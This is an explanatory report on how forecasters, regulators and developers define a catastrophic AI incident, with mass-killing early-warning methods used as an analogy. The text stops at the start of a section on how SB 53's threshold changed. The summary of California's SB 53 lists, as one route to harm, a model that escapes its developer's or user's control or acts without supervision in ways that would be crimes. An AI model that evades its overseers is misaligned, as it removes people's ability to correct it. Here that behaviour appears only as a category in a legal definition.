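# Deciding what counts as a catastrophic AI incident in forecasts and risk assessments

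## What a forecast of catastrophic AI incidents has to define

A catastrophic AI incident is an event involving an AI system whose harm exceeds a stated, very high level. Research groups, AI developers, regulators and insurers have reasons to estimate how likely such events are, but they set the level in different places, from fifty deaths to a tenth of the world's population. They also disagree about what it means for AI to cause harm and whether many small harms add up to one large one. A scope definition settles these questions by stating in full which events a forecast or risk assessment counts.

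Two forecasters can give very different probabilities of an "AI catastrophe" by 2050 without disagreeing, because they may be using the term for different events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a single panel of AI experts gave a median probability of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and 5%, if AI advances rapidly, for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. These estimates are compatible, because nearly any event that killed a tenth of humanity would also meet the 50-death threshold, and an event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

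### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most developed public vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal protections, or property, communities and the environment. This definition is broad enough that training a model on copyrighted material can be an incident, and so can damage to someone's mental health. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, and near misses count as hazards.

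The OECD defines two grades above a plain incident. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious breach of rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. "Disaster" is the nearest OECD term to a catastrophic AI incident, but its definition sets no numerical threshold. A blackout that overwhelmed one small town could qualify, while an accident that killed 200 people in a country with plenty of hospitals might not. A year later, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposed a reporting form that requires a severity label, from hazard up to disaster, but makes the number of deaths and the size of the economic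 loss optional. An analyst who later wanted to count events with more than 1,000 deaths could find reports with a severity label but no death toll.

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains a public archive called the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The database therefore counts a near miss as an incident, whereas the OECD classes it as a hazard. A public allegation can be enough for entry, since the editors do not rule on every factual claim. The editors also consider what averted the harm, so a robot's dangerous movement is a near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

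Harms that have not yet occurred or been detected go into a separate class of "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this class in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* to handle a backlog of reports that did not qualify as incidents, including at least nine about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors had no incident to record without a known misidentification, but rejecting the reports would have hidden a real risk.

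Even a clearly written distinction can become unclear when it is applied. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models label each news article as describing an incident, a hazard or neither, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts near misses as incidents, found no consensus definition as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still listed the boundary between an incident and a near miss as unsettled.

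### The terms of a forecast

A forecaster needs to define a target event, which is narrower than an incident and is the event whose probability they are estimating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes that probability as P(C), where C is a specified catastrophe. It leaves the user to supply the event, the deployment context, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number. C is undefined until the user specifies the event.

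A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past, per year or per case. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled three public databases and, after merging duplicates, counted 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, or roughly 840 a year. Of these, 2,872 (about 270 a year) came from the two databases whose editors select incidents by hand, and the rest came from the OECD's automated monitor. The choice of source alone therefore changes the base rate of "AI incidents" by a factor of three. Neither figure is a base rate for catastrophes, because the AI Incident Database can include events such as a corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension.

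A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, and much of the argument about AI risk is about which class to use. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) gives reasons for and against rival classes. One is intelligent species, which may be relevant because most arguments about superhuman AI are about intelligence as such, although biological causes of extinction may differ from AI-related ones. Another is threats that people have plausibly claimed could end humanity, for which the number of human extinctions so far is necessarily zero.

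Resolution criteria are the written rules by which someone later judges whether the event happened. Loose criteria can spoil a forecast even on a subject much simpler than AI. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because "regularly" and "restaurant" were both open to dispute, and an arbiter had to decide. Tight criteria can exclude events that readers expect to count. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Many readers would have called this a restriction, but it did not count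 because the models had already been released. To avoid such mismatches, Metaculus, a site that hosts public forecasting questions, tells question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to make a question's title match its resolution conditions.

### The five parts of a scope definition

Epidemiologists start a count with a case definition, a standard rule for who counts as ill. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) applies this practice to AI by having the analyst define, before looking at data, who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. Forecasts of catastrophe depend more on severity and cause, so they need a slightly different list of five parts: a severity threshold, a unit of counting, a causal test, the pathways included, and a time window and place.

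The severity threshold is the least harm, in deaths, money or another unit, that makes an event count. Thresholds often join two units with "or", so an event can count by meeting either one. An outage that cost $100 billion but killed nobody would meet the lower of the two thresholds in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

A forecast has to define its unit of counting, because different units can give very different but defensible totals for the same kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. Because a few entries described large groups of users, the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. An estimate based on usage figures came to about 4 million conversations.

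A causal test is the rule for deciding whether AI was involved enough for a harm to count. Editors at the AI Incident Database ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only cause. Perset and colleagues distinguish more kinds of link. The system may cause the harm directly through a malfunction or a wrong output, contribute to it, or fail to act when it should. Indirect links include misuse and human error. A definition that counts only direct causes excludes attacks in which a person uses an AI tool that works properly.

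Pathways are the routes from an AI system to harm, such as a cyberattack, a weapon or an infrastructure failure. A list of pathways should normally end with an "anything else" category, because otherwise unlisted routes implicitly get a probability of zero. Excluding a route can leave much of the risk out of the forecast. For example, civilian rules commonly exclude military uses, but forecasters in the institute's survey most often expected a major harm event to come from infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

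A forecast has to define a time window and a place, and both interact with the harm threshold. One forecaster in the group Samotsvety (2024) cited two Metaculus questions, one on whether AI would kill 10% of humans by 2100 and the other on whether it would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage by 2032. The 2032 question had the higher odds, although its window was 68 years shorter. Neither event includes the other, since a catastrophe in 2080 would satisfy only the 2100 question, so the definitions alone don't determine which is more likely.

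An invented case shows how each part of the definition can affect what counts. In November 2030 a criminal group uses an AI agent to break into the control systems of electricity companies in two neighbouring countries. Two blackouts follow, ten days apart, and 64 people die, 38 in the northern country and 26 in the southern one. Investigators conclude that the group could not have got in without the agent. The forecaster's definition covers the whole world to the end of 2030 and requires at least 50 deaths. It treats one campaign by the same attackers as one event, accepts AI as a cause if the deaths would probably not have happened without it, and includes cyberattacks. The two blackouts therefore count as one catastrophic incident. Each row below changes one part of the definition and keeps the others the same.

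| Part changed | New rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | At least 100 deaths | 64 deaths: does not count |
| Unit of counting | Each blackout is a separate event | 38 and 26 deaths: neither counts |
| Causal test | The AI system must itself malfunction or err | The agent did what the attackers wanted: does not count |
| Pathways included | Accidents only | A deliberate attack: does not count |
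| Time window and place | The northern country only | 38 deaths: does not count |

If an analyst published only "the chance of a catastrophic AI incident by 2030," readers could not tell which of these six forecasts it was.

### How purpose sets the boundary

None of the six is correct in general. The choice depends on what somebody means to do with the answer.

A definition used for early warning has to include events that haven't yet caused harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built an eight-part scheme for deciding which AI incidents call for international attention and tried it on ten cases. A few kinds of event trigger an alert even without confirmed harm, including AI assistance with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The precedent is the World Health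 Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. One of the ten cases was a security hole that had done limited damage in a platform for AI agents. The scheme's near-miss rule still produced an alert, whereas a threshold of fifty deaths would have missed the case. A definition this broad produces false alarms, but they are easier to tolerate in a warning system than in a court.

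A legal duty, by contrast, has to be defined so that whoever is bound by it can check whether it applies. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" starts a reporting deadline of 2 to 15 days, as Sidhu and colleagues note, so a company has to know quickly whether one has occurred. Gomez and colleagues object to the fundamental-rights part of the definition because nobody has yet translated it into signs that a developer could observe in its own data.

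A law's purpose can also exclude whole kinds of harm from the records it produces. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose the risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Anyone who used those filings as a catalogue of AI risks would limit the catalogue to risks that matter to investors.

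Insurers want to know how often losses occur and how large they are, and they can only sell cover for losses they could pay. *Dark Speculation* (2025) observes that the scenarios in the US government's terrorism-insurance programme are cataclysmic but stay local, such as a car bomb in Atlanta, whereas many of the AI scenarios that worry people are global. An insurer may reasonably limit the events it forecasts to losses it could survive, but a government worried about human extinction would exclude the outcomes it cares about most if it used the same limit.

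Ranking risks requires a scale that fits very different harms. In the expert study behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Intangible harm would work badly as a forecasting question, because two honest judges could disagree for years about whether it had happened. It is probably worth keeping in a ranking, because without it a whole class of risks would rank at the bottom only because they are hard to measure.

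A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate how much that release, with its planned safeguards, would add to the chance of harm. A worldwide forecast for 2050 doesn't provide this estimate, because it includes the risk from other companies' systems. The developer's forecast has to be conditional on release, cover the pathways to harm that the model could open, and measure the added risk against what people can already do without the model. The developer also needs separate forecasts for a model that anyone can download and a model that a few vetted firms use under supervision, even if their abilities are identical.

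## How forecasters of mass killing chose the event they predict

Forecasters of mass killing have spent more than twenty years defining which events count, and they can test their definitions on real cases. The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, ranks more than 160 countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing. It is unusually open about its choices. It publishes its definition, its reasons for excluding some killings, its data and code, and an analysis of its model's errors, so outsiders can work out the drawbacks of each choice.

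### Mass killing instead of genocide

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum considered which events to predict before it had a forecasting system. Its *Developing a Public Early Warning System for Genocide and Mass Killing* (2011) summarises a seminar where scholars, former policy makers and staff of non-governmental organisations discussed who could count as a target, how large the killing had to be and whether the killers had to intend to destroy a group. They reached no consensus, but most preferred a broad class, the large-scale intentional killing of civilian groups, to a narrow one that matched the UN Genocide Convention. Many also advised against using the word "genocide" because of its political and legal connotations.

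The Convention is hard to use for counting cases because it covers acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part, and killers rarely state their intentions. It also omits groups that share only a political position. The political scientist Barbara Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, adapted it for statistical work by adding "politicide", the destruction of a group for its political opposition. She required a sustained policy, by a government or by one side in a civil war, from which an observer could infer intent, but set no minimum number of deaths. The killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran therefore met her definition. The 1982 massacres in Beirut's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps did not, because they were brief and isolated.

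Harff listed 37 episodes of genocide or politicide, of which 36 began between 1955 and 1997 and one in December 1998. She merged two pairs that were close in time, then compared the 35 cases with 91 internal wars and collapses of government that had led to neither outcome. Her model used six risk factors, such as autocratic rule and an earlier genocide, and classified 74% of the cases correctly. Its probabilities applied only to countries already in crisis. Genocide or politicide occurred in 35 of these 126 cases, or 28%, a far higher rate than among all countries in an ordinary year. In *New Lessons Learned?*, Hazlett (2011) re-examined the model with more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustment.

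The Early Warning Project's practical reason for not forecasting genocide is that there are too few cases. A statistical model learns by comparing countries where the event happened with countries where it didn't, and 36 events in 43 years give it few examples to learn from. Mass killing, as the project defines it, includes nearly every genocide and many other episodes. The project also wanted to avoid arguments over which conflicts deserve the word "genocide", since those arguments don't always help to prevent killing. The definition does exclude a few cases, such as that of the 900 Baha'is, which would fall below the project's threshold of 1,000 deaths.

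### The parts of the definition

The Early Warning Project counts an event as a mass killing when an armed group's deliberate actions kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians in its own country within a year, and the armed group targeted them as members of a specific group.

| Element | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Armed group | State forces, rebels or a militia, acting as one perpetrator | Deaths spread over several groups that act separately |
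| Deliberate actions | Usually, actions meant to coerce civilians, from which the group could have expected widespread death | Natural disasters, epidemics, accidental deaths in war, unforeseen effects of policy |
| Noncombatant civilians | People outside any military organisation who pose no immediate threat | Soldiers, militia members, active attackers |
| Specific group | Victims whom the killers appear to see as one group, by ethnicity, religion, politics, class, profession or place | Unrelated executions and murders |
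| Same country | Killers and victims in one country | Attacks by foreign forces |
| Scale | 1,000 deaths in a year or less | Smaller massacres and slower killing |

"Deliberate" killing can include forced starvation, forced relocation and the destruction of medical supplies, as well as shooting. The rule about specific groups replaces a requirement of genocidal intent. A researcher applying it has to judge how the killers saw their victims, but not whether they meant to destroy the whole group.

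A forecast of new episodes also needs rules for when an episode starts and ends. Under the rules in the project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024), an episode ends when the perpetrators kill fewer than 100 members of the targeted group a year for three consecutive years, and the first of those years is the end date. In its review of 2023, for example, the project decided that mass killing by Maoist rebels in India had ended in 2019. Once a campaign has passed 1,000 deaths in a year, the project moves its start back to the first year with more than 100. If the evidence is unclear, the project assumes that nothing has changed. Because an episode needs 1,000 deaths in a year to qualify but fewer than 100 a year to end, a conflict that fluctuates around 1,000 deaths a year counts as one long episode rather than several.

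Backdating can change the historical record after a forecast is made. Islamist groups in Burkina Faso killed more than 1,200 civilians in 2023, and the project then dated the start of the mass killing to 2019. Anyone who scored forecasts for 2019 before that decision would have recorded that no mass killing began in Burkina Faso that year. The project's next ranking, *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), moved the country from 29th to 6th, partly because the model's data now included a past mass killing there.

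### Killing across borders

The same-country rule excludes Russian forces' attacks on civilians in Ukraine, the Saudi-led coalition's killings in Yemen and the killing of civilians in the war between Israel and Hamas. The project makes an exception only when it can document close coordination between the foreign group and the government of the victims' country.

The Early Warning Project's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* gives a practical reason for leaving out killings in wars between states. Such wars have been so rare since 1945 that a model has few examples to learn from, and the project has limited staff time for them. The project says the choice implies no judgment about the moral importance of these killings, and points out that the Holocaust spanned many countries. The rule would exclude many of the Holocaust's murders.

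The project said it might reconsider the same-country rule if the project grew, if better data appeared or if wars between states became more common. The Peace Research Institute Oslo has since reported a rise in interstate conflict. It counted 245,000 deaths in battle-related violence in 2025, up from 188,000 in 2024, and attributed the increase mainly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the war in Gaza and the violence in Sudan. The project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025), which came out before those figures, kept the rule. The rule can still be defended on statistical grounds, because a few recent wars add little to a record that spans decades. But it probably excludes more of the world's violence from the forecast now than it did when the project adopted it.

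### From country-years to a ranking

The model's unit is the country-year, meaning one country in one calendar year, such as Chad in 2023. Each country-year has a set of measurements and a yes-or-no outcome, which is whether a new mass killing began there in the following two years.

1. Researchers list past episodes, back to 1960 for killing by states and to 1989 for killing by other armed groups.
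2. They collect possible predictors for every country-year, about 38 in all.
3. They train several algorithms on the data from 1960 to 2015.
4. They test the candidates on data that the training did not use, and choose an accurate one whose results people can still interpret.
5. They enter the latest year's measurements and obtain each country's probability of a new mass killing in the next two calendar years.

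The Early Warning Project's predictors include population, infant mortality, recent coup attempts, battle deaths and any earlier mass killing. According to the data sources page of its *Methodology*, the project uses only reliable measures that cover nearly all countries for many years, because patterns in such a rare event only show up over decades. It leaves out dangerous speech, which might be a useful warning sign, for lack of suitable data.

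The algorithm that won the tests is logistic regression with a restraint called an elastic net. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here p is the probability of a new mass killing, each x is a predictor and each b is a weight that the algorithm estimates from past cases. With dozens of predictors and few mass killings, an algorithm free to choose any weights would fit them to coincidences in the data. The elastic net adds a penalty for large weights, which shrinks them and sets some to zero. The predictors that remain help to predict mass killing but don't necessarily cause it. For example, countries that have not accepted a particular UN protocol on civil and political rights get higher scores, but the project warns that persuading them to accept it would not necessarily prevent any killing.

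The project changed its target event in 2017. Until then it had forecast only mass killing by states, and only one year ahead. It added mass killing by other armed groups and lengthened the window to two years. A longer window gives governments more time to act and makes the event less rare in the data, which helps the model. The project warns readers not to compare its estimates from before and after the change.

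In the 2024 ranking, only Chad, Sudan, Burma and Pakistan had a two-year risk above 10%. A year later, India ranked fourth of 168 countries with 7.5%, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. Where mass killing is already under way, these probabilities are the chance of a new one, not the chance that the killing will continue. Burma's 10.1% in 2024 was the chance of another mass killing, with different killers or victims, in addition to the three the project already counted there.

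### The base rate and the model's record

One or two countries see a new mass killing in an average year. Among 160 countries, that is between 0.6% and 1.25%, or roughly 1% per country-year. The Early Warning Project gives a slightly higher historical figure of 1.4%, but its model's average estimate is 1.6% over two years, or about 0.8% a year. The gap may come from the period counted, since new mass killings were unusually frequent around the end of the Cold War.

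The 1% holds only for one country in one year. Over two years the same country's risk is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. For the whole world in one year, the chance of at least one new mass killing is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%, if countries' risks are independent. All three figures use the same definition of mass killing and differ only in the time window and the place.

With an event this rare, a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 99% of the time. The project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* therefore uses other measures. This 2020 analysis generated forecasts for each year from 1994 as if the project had existed then, producing 4,169 country-year estimates. Of the 33 new mass killings that began in that period, 21 (64%) were in countries the model ranked among the 30 at highest risk. The average score was 8% before a mass killing and 3% otherwise. The model scores a random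 country-year with a new mass killing higher than a random one without about 85% of the time.

The model is much weaker as an alarm. If a score of 4% or more counts as a warning, the model catches 71% of new mass killings but gives about twenty false alarms for every correct one. Some of these false alarms are not clearly mistakes. Sierra Leone scored above 10% from 1994 until 2003, peaking at 25%. No new mass killing began, which was the most likely outcome even at 25%.

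The test probably overstates the model's accuracy a little, because the project chose its algorithm in 2017, when it could already see the outcomes for most of the test years. Only three mass killings had begun between the project's launch in 2015 and the 2020 analysis, and the model ranked two of them in its top 30. Missing data also kept the model from scoring about 3.5% of country-years, but these included three of the 33 new mass killings (9%), among them Syria in 2011. Countries near collapse may be the most likely to lack good statistics. Small adjustments to the model can also change ranks sharply. They moved South Sudan from 86th to 18th in the 2024 list, although its data had hardly changed.

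### What falls outside the definition

Besides its statistical model, the project has run public forecasting questions on whether an armed group would systematically kill 1,000 civilians in a given country. To resolve these questions, it had to decide whether real cases counted. Its *Good Judgment Opinion Pool 2017-18 Examples* (2017) gave forecasters precedents, and Samuels's *Early Warning Project Question Resolutions* explained the decisions for October 2017 to September 2018.

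| Case | Deaths | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2013 | More than 1,100 civilians | Yes | Security forces killed supporters of the Muslim Brotherhood |
| Syria, 2011–16 | More than 1,000 civilians | Yes | The government attacked perceived opponents across the country |
| Yemen, 2015–16 | About 10,000 civilians | No | Little evidence that Yemeni groups targeted civilians systematically; foreign forces don't count |
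| Mexico, 2016 | More than 17,000 homicides | No | Most victims appeared to belong to armed groups in the drug trade |
| China, executions | 1,000 to 5,000 a year | No | Little evidence of a link between the people executed |
| Nigeria, 2017–18 | 3,261 civilians | No | No single coordinated group killed 1,000 |
| Philippines, 2017–18 | About 850 civilians | No | A coordinated campaign, but below the threshold |

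The same-country rule had its largest effect in Yemen. In 2017–18 a foreign-led operation killed 1,785 civilians there, while Yemen's own military, the deadliest perpetrator within the country, killed 508. The question resolved as "no". A forecaster could have predicted that correctly and still missed the main threat to Yemeni civilians. Yemen was ninth in the 2025 ranking, which also covers only the risk from groups inside the country.

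In Nigeria, the result depended on which database was used and whether killings by different militias were counted together. One conflict database, ACLED, attributed 1,653 civilian deaths to a single actor, "Fulani Ethnic Militia", which would have passed the threshold of 1,000 deaths. Another database recorded only 395 civilian deaths in the whole country. Experts on Nigeria whom the project consulted said that the "Fulani Ethnic Militia" was many separate militias with different motives. The project similarly treats the Syrian government's killings as one campaign, but it separates the Sudanese government's killings in Darfur from those in South Kordofan and Blue Nile because the victims, places and starting dates differ. Each of Sudan's two campaigns therefore has to reach the threshold by itself.

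Late evidence can reverse a decision. ACLED had counted 497 civilian deaths in South Sudan during the year. After a new study estimated 23,922 deaths from the war over the same months, the project changed its answer to "yes".

### How the findings change with the definition

Other systems use different criteria. The Political Instability Task Force (2016), a research group that the US government set up, dates a mass killing from the first year with at least 100 intentional civilian deaths, and counts only killing by a state inside its own borders. For a separate dataset, the task force collected reports of atrocities in all countries, including atrocities far below the scale of genocide. Forecasters can't estimate how likely mass violence is to break out in new places if their data come only from places where it is already happening.

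*Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) sets an even lower threshold of 25 deaths in a year but requires more evidence of intent. The killers must mean to destroy a political, ethnic or religious group or to make its members fear for the group's survival. The dataset has 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017, and the Australian National University's *About Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* lists a later update to 2022. The low threshold captures campaigns that outsiders may have stopped early, as in East Timor in 1999. A dataset that begins at 1,000 deaths would miss such campaigns, and a model trained on it would treat those countries as having had no mass killing.

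Users of the dataset can also choose their own criteria for genocide and politicide. Butcher and colleagues count 72 cases from 1955 to 2017 when they require at least 1,000 deaths over an episode and either public statements of intent or signs of systematic preparation. The Task Force's list, which builds on Harff's definition, has 44 for the same years.

They then ran the same regression on several definitions to see which country features tend to precede the event. Compared with closed autocracies, and with other factors held equal, electoral democracies had about a fifth of the odds of a state-led mass killing with 1,000 deaths, but nearly twice the odds of a targeted mass killing. Whether a forecaster would associate electoral democracy with lower or higher risk therefore depends on which of these two reasonable definitions they use. Most of the reversal comes from who did the killing.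 When the researchers split their own data by perpetrator, electoral democracies had about a quarter of the odds of targeted killing by governments, but more than nine times the odds of targeted killing by other armed groups.

Some differences between the definitions are less certain. Butcher and colleagues found that richer countries had a lower risk of genocide in the team's own data but found no significant difference in the Task Force's, and suggested that the Task Force's coding might be noisier. But both estimates have wide margins of error, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Civil war raised the risk under every definition they tried.

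Some forecasters would rather not use a threshold. Håvard Hegre, a conflict researcher at Uppsala University, made this case in an essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022). For armed conflicts in 2020, a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year barely included the fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region and excluded Mali and Burkina Faso. A threshold of 500 added those two but still excluded Cameroon. A threshold of 25 added relatively quiet countries such as Algeria. Hegre saw no fundamental difference between the conflicts on either side of these thresholds.

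Hegre proposed forecasting the number of deaths in each month, with a probability distribution around it. A forecast might give a 5% chance of more than 1,000 deaths, a 50% chance of more than 500 and a 95% chance of more than 100, and each user could look up the probability for the threshold that mattered to them. This also makes scoring fairer. If 1,000 people die, a forecast of 900 is much better than a forecast of 200, but a yes-or-no test with the line at 1,000 counts both as equally wrong. He acknowledged that such models are harder to build. At the time, his own system, VIEWS, still predicted whether at least 25 people would die in a country in a given month. PRIO has since published VIEWS forecasts as estimated numbers of battle deaths.

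### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters can apply the reasoning that led to the choice of mass killing. If the event they care about most is too rare to study, they may find more cases in a broader class that contains it, such as AI incidents with at least 50 deaths rather than at least a million. The broader class helps only if its smaller events resemble the larger ones. Including mass killings by armed groups other than states reversed the association with electoral democracy, even though those groups and states committed similar acts. The corrected court filings in the AI Incident Database have much less in common with an attack on a power grid.

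The way the project handles exclusions is also worth copying. It names the wars it leaves out, explains why, says that leaving them out is not a moral judgment, and lists what could make it reconsider. An AI forecast that omitted military systems could do the same in a paragraph. Geographical limits would need more care. The same AI model can run in many countries at once, so a rule that required the cause and the victims to be in one country could exclude many of the scenarios that worry people.

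The statistical method is much harder to transfer to AI. The project could test its model on 33 new mass killings since 1994, but forecasters of AI catastrophes have few or no past cases to learn from. Whether there are any may depend on the causal test. Abdulshafi, in an essay for Zapata and colleagues, recounts that UN investigators in 2018 found that people had used Facebook to organise and incite violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and blamed the company's slow response. Facebook uses machine learning to rank posts, so those killings might count as an AI catastrophe under a loose test, but probably not under one that required the AI system to be a main cause.

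AI also has no natural counterpart to the country-year. Most countries last for decades, and governments and international bodies collect data on them every year. An analyst of AI could count by calendar year, developer-year or model-year, and the base rate would depend on the choice. If one catastrophe had occurred in five years, with ten developers active and a hundred models in use throughout, the rate would be 20% per calendar year, 2% per developer-year and 0.2% per model-year. Even if analysts agreed on a unit, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may differ so much in capability that the earlier one's record is little help in estimating the later one's risk.

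## Definitions already used by legislators, agencies and developers

Analysts can borrow a scope definition instead of writing their own. California and New York have defined catastrophic AI risk in law, the EU's AI Act defines "serious incidents" and "systemic risks", and several developers have published the level of harm that their safety policies aim to prevent. Using one of these definitions reduces argument over wording, and readers can look it up. But the drafters were deciding who must publish, report or withhold something, so their wording may not be clear enough for an outsider to judge years later whether an event met the definition.

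The table splits nine definitions into the five parts of a scope definition. For SB 53, it uses the text California enacted on 29 September 2025, and for the RAISE Act, New York's text as revised on 3 April 2026. The AI Act dates from June 2024 and its Code of Practice from July 2025. The company rows use OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023, since rewritten) and a framework from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, that reviewers quoted in December 2025. The last row comes from an October 2026 study at Harvard's Belfer Center.

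| Definition | Severity threshold | Unit of counting | Causal test | Pathways | Time and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | A single incident | The developer's model materially contributes | Three listed routes | No window; harm anywhere |
| RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | Same as SB 53 | Same | Same | Same | No window; models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
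| AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm of several other kinds | An incident or malfunction | Direct or indirect | Any | No window; EU law |
| AI Act, "systemic risk" | "Significant impact", with no number | A risk, not an event | Specific to the most capable general-purpose models | Four named in the Code, others open | No window; EU market |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | Not stated | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | None |
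| Anthropic (2023), "catastrophic risk" | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | The model is the direct cause, and the harm would not have happened without it | Misuse and autonomous action | None |
| Google DeepMind, "severe harm" | No number | Not stated | Not stated | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | None |
| xAI, "catastrophic malicious use event" | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion | An event | A request to the model poses the risk | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberterrorism against infrastructure | None |
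| Belfer Center, major AI-enabled terror event | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | A terrorism incident | "AI-enabled" | Terrorism | None |

None of the nine definitions has a time window, since a legal duty or a company policy applies until somebody changes it. A forecaster who uses one of them has to add the dates.

### What California's SB 53 counts

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

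- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human supervision, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

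SB 53's list of routes to harm leaves out ordinary accidents. If a model running a regional power grid misread its sensors and caused a blackout in which 80 people died, the deaths would probably not count. The model would not have helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and such a mistake would rarely be murder or assault. A forecast that copied SB 53's definition would therefore exclude most infrastructure errors, which were among the most likely routes to major harm in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

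The statute also has four exclusions. Harm doesn't count if it comes from information that was publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Harm from lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count, which excludes most American military use. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count unless the model materially contributed to it. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as a loss of property, so if an AI-caused outage cut a company's market value by $200 billion, that loss would not count towards the $1 billion.

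The first of these is harder to apply than it looks. After a chemical attack, someone would have to compare the information the attackers got from the model with the published literature and decide whether the two were "substantially similar". Specialists could easily disagree, and some of the evidence would be too dangerous to publish.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second, slightly wider definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers any foundation model from a frontier developer, including models below the computing threshold. The law can therefore protect an employee who reports a risk from a small model, even though its other chapters don't require the developer to assess that risk. A citation of "the SB 53 definition" is ambiguous unless it also gives the chapter.

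### How the bill got from 100 people to 50

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. Two analyses that legislative staff prepared for hearings show how the definition changed over the following summer.

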